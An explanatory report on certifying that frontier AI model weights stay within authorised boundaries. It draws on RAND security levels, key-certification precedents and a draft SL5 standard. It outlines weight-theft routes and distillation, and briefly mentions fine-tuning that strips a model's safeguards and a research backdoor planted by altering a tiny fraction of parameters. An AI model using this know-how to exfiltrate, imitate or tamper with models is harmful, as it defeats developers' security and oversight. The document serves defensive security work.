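# Certifying that frontier AI model weights stay within authorised storage and access boundaries

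## Model weights, how they are protected, and what a certificate is

Model weights are the numbers that store what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has learned. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the trained model. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of fragments of text, until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and compatible code, and can pay for enough computing power, can run the model.

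Most developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights secret and hold them inside an authorised boundary. This boundary specifies where the weights may exist and which people and programs may read them there. Exfiltration means moving the weights, or a usable copy of them, outside the boundary. A certificate for weights would be a formal statement from an independent body that the weights stay inside it. Devices that guard cryptographic keys already carry certificates of roughly this kind, but a key is tiny and rarely has to leave its device, while weights are much larger and are moved more often.

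### How large the weights are

The size of a set of weights is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bits each one takes up. Companies with closed models rarely publish these figures, so this section uses an open model instead, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the published files at 1.56 terabytes. K3 is a fair proxy for a frontier model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at its release, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-style knowledge work.

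Moonshot stores K3 in a four-bit format. At 16 bits per number, a common format for training, it would fill about 5.6 terabytes. Developers routinely round weights to fewer bits, which they call quantisation, because smaller weights are cheaper to run. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one Alibaba model at 56.9 gibibytes in 16 bits and 29.0 in eight. Both versions work, so someone guarding the largest file of a model has to guard the smaller ones too.

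### One set of weights, from training to backup

Closed developers do not describe where all the copies of their model weights are. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this for the team's own models, because the team released nearly everything it made. Its largest model has 379 billion parameters, and the final weights take up 758 gigabytes.

The first copies appear during training. Training runs on many accelerators at once (chips built for the arithmetic involved, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), and the training software periodically saves the current weights to storage as a checkpoint. Checkpoints let the developer restart after a crash, or go back and try something different. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints for its largest model, and if each is as big as the final weights, they come to about 52 terabytes. Late checkpoints are themselves valuable. The team averaged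 the last ones from the first training stage to make the starting point for the next. It then trained five variants from a single checkpoint, specialising in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them into one model in a few minutes. After more training, it also made eight-bit and four-bit versions.

To answer users, a developer loads the weights into the memory of accelerator chips. A model of K3's size does not fit on one chip, so the serving software splits it into pieces, called shards, across several. It also runs full copies of the model in parallel to handle more traffic. According to *WeightBridge* (2026), training and serving programs split the weights differently, and logically equivalent weights can differ in shape, order and packing. An inspector who knows the exact bytes of the stored file therefore cannot count on finding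 them in an accelerator's memory.

Copying becomes constant in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. The attempts usually run on separate machines, which need fresh weights after each update:

- The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends updated weights from the training chips to every chip in a fleet of full replicas, with no stop in ordinary memory or remote storage.
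- *fabric-lib* (2025) reports the same kind of transfer for a model of a trillion parameters, from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs, in 1.3 seconds. At eight bits per number that is roughly a terabyte.
- In *RLBoost* (2025), each training machine also places the full weights in its ordinary processor memory, so that a serving machine that joins midway can pull the latest version at once. The serving machines there are spare capacity that a cloud provider can take back, and the list of machines holding the weights changes as they come and go.

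The size of a frontier model's weights does little to hinder copying inside a data centre, where the internal network can move a whole copy in about a second. Size matters more on the links out of the data centre, which are much slower.

Backup copies are easy to neglect because nobody uses them from day to day. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways to steal a model, and warns that one such copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence. It also lists five environments in which a model needs protecting: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and on-premises deployment. In on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model, and the weights sit on machines that don't belong to the developer.

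### Why theft matters

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that a thief might work it out from the weights.

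*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the theft of research ideas, says that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer filters and logs their use and can close their accounts. The thief can train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

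### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the shared vocabulary for protecting weights comes from that 2024 report. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Others include bribery, extortion, tampered equipment from a supplier, wiretaps and an armed break-in. The list also includes model distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without copying the weights.

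RAND then sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales but rename the security levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from their own levels for research ideas.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Rough resources for one operation | What a system at the matching SL does |
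|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | It likely stops amateur attempts. |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | It likely stops most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target. |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | It likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders. |
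| 4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | It likely stops most standard operations of such services. |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One could plausibly claim that it stops most such operations. |

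RAND defines the lower security levels by the attacks a system can "likely" stop, but it defines SL5, the highest level, by the attacks a system can plausibly be claimed to stop. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

The levels are defined by which attackers fail, which nobody can observe directly, so RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum. Under the SL2 benchmark, the developer regulates and monitors copies of the weights across its network. SL3 adds software interfaces that make copying harder for authorised staff, and two independent layers of security. SL4 raises the number of layers to four and adds confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. SL5 raises the number of layers to eight and adds a completely isolated network, except for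 production use.

It is uncertain how well the measures listed for each level would achieve the protection intended, especially at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An examiner could use the SL4 list to establish that the measures are present, but would still need contested expert judgement to conclude that they keep a state out.

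RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes them as preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A certification scheme would also need an examiner, a rule for passing and failing, and an expiry date for the result.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and attestation

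People use these five words loosely, and a company can gain a lot from the confusion. Suppose a pharmacy keeps vaccines in a fridge that must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius.

**Evaluation** is testing and examining something against stated requirements. For example, an engineer evaluating a pharmacy's fridge puts calibrated thermometers on every shelf, opens and shuts the door as staff would on a busy day, and compares the readings with the permitted range. The pharmacy may hire the engineer or do the work itself.

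**An audit** is a systematic examination of an organisation's records and practices to see whether it does what its rules require. An auditor checking a pharmacy's fridge, for example, reads the temperature logs, asks who responds to the alarm at night, and checks whether anyone responded the last time it rang. A pharmacy whose fridge passes every test can still fail the audit, for instance if nobody responded to the alarm.

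**Certification** is an independent body's formal statement that it found stated requirements met for a given scope and period. For example, a certificate might cover one fridge at one address for twelve months. It would not cover a second fridge in the back room, though a reader who overlooks the scope may think it does.

In **accreditation**, a national body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial enough to certify vaccine fridges, without inspecting the pharmacy's fridge itself.

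**Attestation** has two meanings. Among auditors, it is a signed statement that something meets requirements, such as the pharmacist's own signed declaration. In computing, remote attestation is a signed report from a chip identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The equivalent for the fridge would be a sealed sensor that reports its serial number, software version and the current temperature, with a signature the pharmacist cannot forge. Such a report can be very reliable about the sensor, but it would not show whether somebody had taken a vial home.

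How well model weights are protected is separate from how much confidence an examination of that protection justifies, so strong protection can exist without strong evidence of it, and vice versa.

### Who would rely on a certificate for weights

There is some demand for outside checks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, as the paper discloses. Different readers would want different things from a certificate, and the ranking does not settle what it should state.

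A customer that has trained a private version of a model on its own records would want to know that this version also stays inside the boundary, since weights can retain traces of their training data. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the developer needs the reassurance instead, and the certificate would have to describe the customer's machine room.

To price the risk of theft, an insurer would ask how many copies of the weights exist, who can reach them, and which changes after the examination would void the certificate. It could not rely much on a developer's clean record. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone notices.

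A regulator would want to know which class of attacker the finding covers, at which sites and from what date, and whether the developer chose what the examiner could see. Several companies have promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but without a common standard a regulator cannot tell whether two companies that make the same promise have done the same thing.

Rival states are the hardest readers of a certificate to satisfy. One government might want proof that a model has stayed in the data centres where another government promised to keep it, or that no third party has obtained it. It would have little reason to trust a certifier from the other side. It may also be an OC5 attacker that the defences are meant to stop, so the developer cannot show it how those defences work. The SL4 benchmark already calls for developers to treat details of their weight security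 as sensitive.

Neither these readers nor a certifier can search the world for stray copies of a model's weights, so the question is what an outsider could honestly certify about where the weights are.

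## Why a certificate for a private key does not carry over to weights

Code signing is the closest precedent for certifying where a secret is kept. A software publisher signs each program it releases with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who steals the private key can make malware pass for the publisher's own software. The companies that vouch for publishers therefore require proof that the key sits inside tested hardware and cannot leave it. This kind of proof does not carry over to weights, because it depends on properties of keys that weights mostly lack.

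### How a hardware security module keeps a key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, sometimes as small as a USB token, that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. The device normally generates each key with its own random number generator, so the key never exists anywhere else.

To sign a program, the publisher's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, often 32 bytes long, and sends only the hash to the device. The device computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and returns the signature. The device does the same amount of work for a ten-gigabyte game as for a ten-kilobyte script.

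Programs usually reach an HSM through an interface called PKCS #11, whose official text is *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) from the industry standards consortium OASIS. According to Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects*, an online copy of the interface's rules for private keys, every such key has a "sensitive" setting and an "extractable" setting. Software can turn "sensitive" on and "extractable" off, but it cannot reverse either change. After either one, the device will not reveal the secret parts of the key unencrypted.

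Two more flags record whether the key has always been sensitive and whether it has never been extractable. An outsider who trusts the device can therefore learn from the key's current flags that no program could ever have exported it. An extractable key can also leave the device in encrypted form, which engineers call wrapping. Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, a later version of the text, has a setting that allows wrapping only under encryption keys flagged as trusted.

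### What a laboratory tests

These settings give little protection if someone can open the case and read the memory. The main standard for checking the device itself is the US government's FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the device and sends a report to the validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST's *Modules In Process List* describes validation as a joint effort in which the programme, the laboratory or the vendor may need to take the next step.

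The tests cover eleven areas, including the device's interfaces, how operators log in, physical security, how the device creates and erases keys, and how it tests itself. NIST took the detailed requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, now in its third edition as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). All four levels use the same cryptographic techniques, but higher levels have stronger protection around them. The table draws on two vendors' summaries, Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* and AMD's *Physical Security*.

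| FIPS 140-3 level | What the level adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The device uses approved algorithms. It needs no specific physical protection. |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, and operators log in by role. |
| 3 | The device detects tampering and at once erases its unprotected secrets. Operators log in as individuals. The vendor builds in protection against abnormal conditions, such as extreme temperatures, or the device undergoes rigorous testing under them. |
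| 4 | Detection and response cover the whole enclosure. Protection against abnormal conditions is compulsory, and so is protection against faults that an attacker induces on purpose. |

Higher levels also require more detailed evidence. According to an overview by atsec (2019), a company that tests such devices, the vendor's own testing moves from functional tests to low-level tests as the levels rise. For attacks that have no agreed test, the vendor only has to describe its defence at the lower levels, but at Level 4 it must also supply requirements that a laboratory can test. The main addition in FIPS 140-3 was coverage of non-invasive attacks, in which the attacker infers the key from something like the device's power consumption without opening the case.

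NIST warns in the standard that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and it leaves the remaining risk with the operator. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard was not designed with nation-states explicitly in scope. NIST's stated aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains, which is hard when the target is a model that cost $100 million or more to train. Even if a frontier model fitted inside a Level 4 device, the certificate would not establish whether the device could keep out an OC5 attacker.

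### Proving that a particular key is in the device

A laboratory's certificate covers a type of device, so it does not show whether a particular publisher's key is inside one. Key attestation provides that evidence. The manufacturer installs a signing key in each device at the factory. When the device generates a new key for its owner, it signs a record stating that it generated the key and will not export it. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate can check that record.

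The rules on when publishers need such proof come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certification authorities and the software companies that rely on them. A certification authority checks who a publisher is and then issues a code-signing certificate, a signed file that ties the publisher's identity to its public key. This is different from the laboratory certificate for the device. Morton (2022), in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys*, explained that the Forum tightened its rules because publishers with ordinary certificates could generate their keys in software, which made the keys easy to distribute and so easier to compromise.

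Since 1 June 2023, publishers have had to generate, store and use these keys in certified hardware. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the minimum is Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, or a set level under a separate scheme called Common Criteria. The authority must also verify this, in one of seven ways:

- It ships the publisher a device with the keys already inside.
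- It checks a key attestation.
- It prescribes the software library and the device that the publisher uses together.
- It accepts an internal or external IT audit.
- It accepts a report on the settings of a cloud service that holds the key.
- It relies on the signed report of an approved auditor who watched the publisher create the key.
- It accepts an agreement that the publisher uses a signing service, which holds the key in certified hardware on the publisher's behalf.

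These seven assurances vary a lot in strength. A key attestation comes from the hardware, while an internal audit is the publisher's own claim, supported by some documentation. Keys therefore don't set a uniform precedent for weights, and people who want "the same thing as for keys" should decide which of the seven they mean.

### The argument from analogy

Take the strongest version, a key generated in a Level 3 device and confirmed by attestation. A certifier can make a confident statement about it because five things are true:

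1. The secret is small and exact.
2. One device can hold it and do all the work with it.
3. The device's outputs provably reveal almost nothing about it.
4. The owner can count the copies.
5. If the key may have leaked, the owner can revoke and replace it.

If weights had the same properties as a private key, a certifier could test one kind of box, check a signed record from each box and issue the same statement.

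### A copy of the weights need not be exact

The smallest elliptic-curve key that the Forum allows is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and the published files of Kimi K3 are about 49 billion times larger. The bigger difference is that a key, unlike a set of weights, works only if every bit is correct. A key with one wrong bit produces signatures that fail every check. A thief who is missing a few bits can guess them, though each further missing bit doubles the number of possible guesses. Mathematical shortcuts can rebuild some kinds of key from a large enough part, but the thief still ends up with either the exact key or nothing usable.

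Weights tolerate damage because each step of a model's calculation adds up many numbers, and small errors in them tend to cancel out. This is why quantised models, which store weights with fewer bits, still work. Developers can also prune a model by deleting the weights or whole layers that contribute least, then repair much of the damage with further training. A thief who obtained most of a model could attempt the same repair. It would take computing power, and the result would probably be worse than the original, but it could still be useful. A defender therefore has to plan around the fewest bits from which an outsider could rebuild a useful model, which can be well below the size of the file.

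Fine-tuning also makes copies harder to recognise. A short extra round of training slightly changes many of the weights, which gives the new file a completely different hash even though the two models have nearly the same abilities. A certificate that identified the weights by their hash would therefore not cover versions fine-tuned from them. Some of those versions are more worrying than the original. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few training examples removed a model's safeguards while leaving its full capabilities intact.

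### No single device can do the work

Signing with a private key is a small calculation on a few dozen bytes. A large language model uses billions of weights to produce each token, so the weights have to be in the accelerator's fast memory. The chip also needs them unencrypted when it calculates.

If each accelerator had 200 gigabytes of memory, K3 would need at least eight accelerators for the weights alone. A developer that ran 1,000 copies to keep up with demand would have unencrypted pieces of the model on at least 8,000 chips, in servers that also run operating systems, drivers and network software.

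The premise about one device is slightly idealised, because key owners make copies too. Certification authorities keep backups, and the CA/Browser Forum requires them to plan for storing critical cryptographic material at a second site. But a key's owner can put each copy in another device of the same tested type, so the laboratory's findings apply to all of them. AI developers have no such tested device for a model. Gekker and colleagues note that existing HSMs contain relatively simple chips, and that putting a whole accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure is substantially harder. They propose a secure weight module that would do this, and expect it to be several years from production. Until then, protection depends on what they describe as a stack of dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it.

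### Every answer reveals something about the model

An HSM can keep answering signing requests safely because digital signature schemes come with a security argument. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker who chooses messages and collects a huge number of signatures on them still cannot work out the key or forge a new signature. The argument assumes that the device follows the procedure correctly. A faulty random number generator can make two signatures enough to reveal some kinds of key, and the device's power consumption can leak information about the key that the signatures don't. These risks are a large part of why laboratories test HSMs.

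No such argument exists for model weights. A toy model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, and output *a* times its first input plus *b* times its second. The inputs (1, 0) return *a* and the inputs (0, 1) return *b*, so two queries reveal the entire model. A real language model is far too large and complex to solve for every weight this way, and its users generally see words instead of the underlying numbers. But an attacker can get a useful model without recovering the original weights.

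The attacker can instead use distillation, training an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues warn that this could produce a functionally equivalent model, even if the secure weight module were perfect. They call distillation an open problem for many uses of AI.

Developers have some partial defences. They can return only the most likely words instead of the full set of probabilities, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, add carefully measured noise to the outputs, or watch for customers whose questions look like an attempt at extraction. The first two reduce what each answer reveals, and the noise makes it less precise. But strengthening these defences eventually makes the product worse. A signature is useful to its recipient even though it reveals nothing about the key. Customers pay for a model's answers because they contain some of what the model has learned, and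 an imitator can learn from the same answers.

Certifiers today have no accepted method for calculating an upper limit on how much of a model a million answers give away. Gekker and colleagues credit decades of cryptographic research with making HSM operations provably safe, but write that "no equivalent body of work yet exists for AI inference" (running a trained model to get answers). This is an expert judgement, not a proof that such work is impossible.

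A certificate about files does not rule out distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the original's outputs. It could be true that no copy of the weights left the boundary while the competitor runs a close imitation. The competitor still has to pay for its own training, and the imitation may be poor on subjects the competitor never asked the original about, so distillation is not the same loss as theft. A certificate could reasonably exclude distillation, as long as readers can see the exclusion.

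### Nobody can witness the moment the weights come into existence

The never-extractable flag is informative because it covers a key from its creation inside the device. Certification authorities go further for their most important keys. When an authority creates a root key, on which all its other certificates depend, the Forum's rules require it to follow a written script, and a qualified auditor either watches or records the whole process on video. An authority that retires certain timestamping keys must either log their removal in a ceremony that at least two trusted staff witness and sign, or destroy every copy, including backups. Counting a key's copies is fairly easy when its creation and removal are witnessed and the hardware blocks exports in between.

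Weights have no such starting point, because their value builds up gradually during training. By the time a final model is ready to certify, there may be dozens of checkpoints, some nearly as good, plus copies that engineers made for testing.

A developer could load the finished weights into a protected system in a ceremony, but this would be like importing a key that someone had generated in software. The system can show that no copy leaves it from then on, but it can't show that no copy existed before. Morton described the same weakness in pre-2023 code-signing keys. The Forum fixed it by requiring publishers to generate keys in the hardware. The equivalent for weights would be to do the entire training run inside the protected system. Otherwise, the count of copies depends on the developer's records and on how well an outsider can check them.

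### A stolen model keeps working

A code-signing key is valuable because other people's computers trust it, and they can stop trusting it after a theft. The CA/Browser Forum requires a certificate authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised the key. The authority can backdate the revocation to cover malware that the thief has already signed. It updates its published list of revoked certificates at least every seven days, and software can check the list and reject the signatures. The publisher generates a new key, and the authority may issue a certificate for it. Even if nobody notices the theft, the certificate eventually expires. New code-signing certificates have lasted at most 460 days since March 2026, down from 39 months.

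Revocation does not work against someone who has stolen the weights, because they can run the model on their own computers, which do not check a revocation list. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of GPT-4's class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so the expense would stop few people. The developer can train a new model, but that costs far more than generating a new key, and the stolen model still works as well as before, losing value only as better models come out.

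Replacing a stolen key does not always undo the harm. If a thief uses a stolen decryption key to read a company's files, the company can replace the key, but the thief has still read the files. Stolen weights are more like those files than like a signing key. The code-signing rules can tolerate an occasional failure because there is a good way to recover from one. A scheme for weights would have to focus almost entirely on prevention and early detection.

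### Size also helps the defender

Their size makes weights easier to protect than a private key in some ways. RAND treats it as an advantage because terabytes of data are harder to copy unnoticed. A 256-bit key fits on a scrap of paper. RAND worries that an engineer could memorise a model's architecture, but nobody could memorise its weights. At one million bits per second, sending a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond, while sending K3's published files takes about 144 days.

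A hardware security module (HSM) must stop every bit of a key from leaving because a key has so few bits. Model weights are much larger, so their defenders can let some data out and still be safe, as long as the total stays well below the size of the smallest usable copy. Certifiers can therefore use measurements of outgoing data as evidence, which they could not do for keys.

However, this advantage applies only to routes that someone measures and limits. A thief could still carry terabytes out on a portable drive, and compression reduces the amount they have to move. Distillation also gets around the limit, because the data it uses is ordinary customer traffic.

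RAND also observes that most people who use weights do not need to read all of them freely. A researcher testing how a model responds to a set of questions can submit them and receive the results without being able to copy the weights. Like an HSM, the copy-resistant interfaces in RAND's SL3 benchmark give users a few permitted operations instead of the secret itself, but they cannot provide the mathematical guarantee about what those operations reveal.

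### What survives from the key precedent

Better hardware could fix some of these failures. Engineers may eventually build enclosures that hold a large model, and developers could train inside a protected system, which would make the count of copies more believable. Better hardware would do much less to prevent distillation, and it would not let the owner recall stolen weights. A certificate for weights therefore cannot provide the key certificate's central assurance, that the secret's usefulness stays inside the enclosure and that the owner can cancel the secret if the enclosure fails.

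The two-part proof used for keys does carry over to weights. Laboratories test a type of device slowly and thoroughly, and attestation then ties each new key to a device of that type in moments. Weights need the same split because the testing is slow. NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, yet certificates under the older standard stayed active until 21 September 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, counted 285 devices under active review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratory testing. A developer that releases a new model every few months could not wait in such a queue for each one. An examiner would do better to certify the protected system once and have the developer show that each new set of weights went into it.

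A developer can encrypt the weights wherever they are stored or in transit. The decryption key is then a small, exact secret that fits in an HSM, so the precedent for certifying private keys applies to it in full. This protects every encrypted copy of the weights, but not the weights once a chip has decrypted them.

Several practices used to certify devices that hold private keys would carry over to weights with little change. The people who test a device do not work for its vendor, a separate body reviews their report, and certificates expire. ISO/IEC also requires an explicitly defined perimeter around all of a device's components, to make clear what the tests covered. That perimeter is harder to draw for weights because it has to include training clusters, serving fleets and backups.

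The Forum also forbids an authority from putting anything in a certificate that would mislead people about what it verified. One of its examples is a certificate that implies a key is confined to a smart card when the authority issued the certificate remotely and could not check. Under the same rule, a certifier of weights could describe the machines it examined and the exits it tested, but could not state that no other copy of the weights exists.

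## What counts as inside the boundary

Someone has to define the boundary in writing before a certifier can describe what it examined. For model weights, this takes four lists: the objects the certificate covers, the places where they may be stored or used, the people and programs that may access them, and the operations each person or program may perform. If any list has a gap, a developer can lose control of a usable model and still comply with its certificate.

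### Which objects

The boundary should cover the file of final weights, the version customers use. It should also cover late checkpoints, four-bit versions and fine-tuned variants, because each would be nearly as useful to a thief.

Adapters are easier to forget. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights. Suppose a model has a table of 100 million weights, with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. In a common design, the developer adjusts it by adding the product of two thin tables, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000. The thin tables contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as the original. If the underlying model is secret, an outsider can do little with the adapter alone. But if a bank trains an adapter for a public model on its own records, the adapter, which may fit on a phone, is the only private part.

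Training updates raise a similar problem. Each training step adds a correction to the weights, so someone who has last month's checkpoint and every correction since then can calculate today's weights without copying today's file.

A rule would work better than a list of file names, which would soon be out of date because developers constantly make new versions. The certificate could cover a named model and everything the developer computes from its weights by further training, rounding, pruning or merging, until the developer publishes or destroys the result. The rule needs an exception for the model's answers, which also come from the weights but are supposed to reach customers.

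To apply the rule to an unlabelled file, an examiner would need a record of where the file came from. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports related guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies recommend checking a file's origin with a cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, because tests only reveal how a model behaves. For a closed model, the record would have to be the developer's own log of which files it made from which others, and somebody would have to check that log.

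Know-how about training cannot be inventoried as a list of objects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They write that insights, unlike weights, generally "cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact". Insights are in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and an engineer can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. They identify 44 attack vectors against insights. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, limiting where complete insights are kept and who needs to know them.

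A certifier could check whether a company compartmentalises its research, but not what a departing engineer remembers. A certificate for weights should therefore explicitly exclude research insights, or readers may assume it covers all of the company's secrets.

### Storing, reading and using

The list of places should distinguish where the weights are stored from where they can be read. If a server in another city holds an encrypted backup and the key stays at the developer's main site, the weights are stored on that server but nobody there can read them. An accelerator needs the weights unencrypted to run the model, so any machine room with working accelerators is a place where someone might read them. A developer can accept many storage sites if it decrypts the weights in only a few places.

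The list of authorised locations also needs to specify how large an area each entry covers. "Frankfurt" could mean all of a cloud provider's data centres there, one building or one locked rack. If staff carry drives between sites, the vehicle also counts as a location.

Holding a file is also different from being able to use the model, as these examples show:

| Who | Holds a copy | Can read the weights | Can use the model |
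|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who sends questions over the internet | No | No | Yes |
| A storage company with an encrypted backup and no key | Yes | No | No |
| A customer whose own machines run the model in hardware that hides the weights | Yes | Not if the hardware works | Yes |
| An engineer with full control of a serving machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who can read the weights can also change them. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that once other organisations hold a model's weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

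The list of operations matters because different uses of the weights require different permissions. A research team may need to run tests on the weights without copying them to another machine. The serving software has to load them into memory but does not need to write them to a portable drive. Permission to change the weights deserves its own entry. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A model sabotaged this way might never leave the boundary, so a certificate that covers only the location of the weights would still be accurate despite the tampering.

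The list of people is the hardest to define. In a table of controls, RAND advises developers to encrypt weights and restrict access to "authorized personnel only". This is sensible, but the advice does not specify who those people are. People without permission may also be able to reach the weights, such as the technician who replaces broken parts or the administrator who controls the server's software. A useful list would include both groups and state what stops those without permission from reading the weights. It should also include auditors if they get access to the weights.

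### The SL5 Task Force's layout

The most detailed published layout for such a boundary is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) written for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The acknowledgements name security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

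RAND has also adapted the NIST catalogue, but for a less ambitious target. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND expects developers to be able to introduce them within six to 12 months.

The SL5 draft places one protected area inside another. The outermost is the Red Zone, a physically hardened area with no windows where possible, no wireless devices and a double set of interlocking doors at each entrance. A company can have Red Zones in several cities. Encrypted lines join them into the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

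Weight Enclaves sit inside that network. They contain the machines that need direct access to the weights for training, answering questions, fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and data too large to send at that rate travels on encrypted physical media.

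The draft fills in the four lists as follows:

| List | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | It protects "covered models", which pass capability thresholds. | The developer sets the thresholds. The draft has no separate rules for checkpoints, quantised copies, backups or retired models. |
| Places | Covered models stay in Weight Enclaves, apart from transfers on encrypted media. | An enclave might be a rack, a room or a building. |
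| People and programs | Only staff at the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two must always be present. Enclaves run only tested and signed code. | Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to resist the most capable states. |
| Operations | Sensitive operations on covered models need two people's approval, and at least one of the two must hold the highest clearance. | The developer decides which operations count. |

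The rule on signed code would greatly change researchers' daily work. They usually try an idea by typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and typing a few more, but the draft bans this interactive coding inside enclaves. A researcher who wanted to examine the weights would have to write the program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before running it. Faster experiments would take place in the wider SL5 Network, on machines that cannot read the covered weights.

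The SL5 Network also has no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research, and which gains more from using them internally than from selling access. If that company also sold access to the same model over the internet, it would need copies in another system, and a certificate for the enclaves would not cover them. RAND's SL5 benchmark handles this by exempting production use from full network isolation.

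Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves sites. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### The cost for distributed training

A developer may want to spread one training run over several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. In the usual method, each site trains on different data. After every step, the sites exchange gradients (the corrections each has calculated) and apply the combined result. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a full set of gradients at 16 bits per number is about 5.6 terabytes. If the sites were separate Weight Enclaves, the cap on outgoing data would be too low to send that much over the network, and staff would have to carry it on drives.

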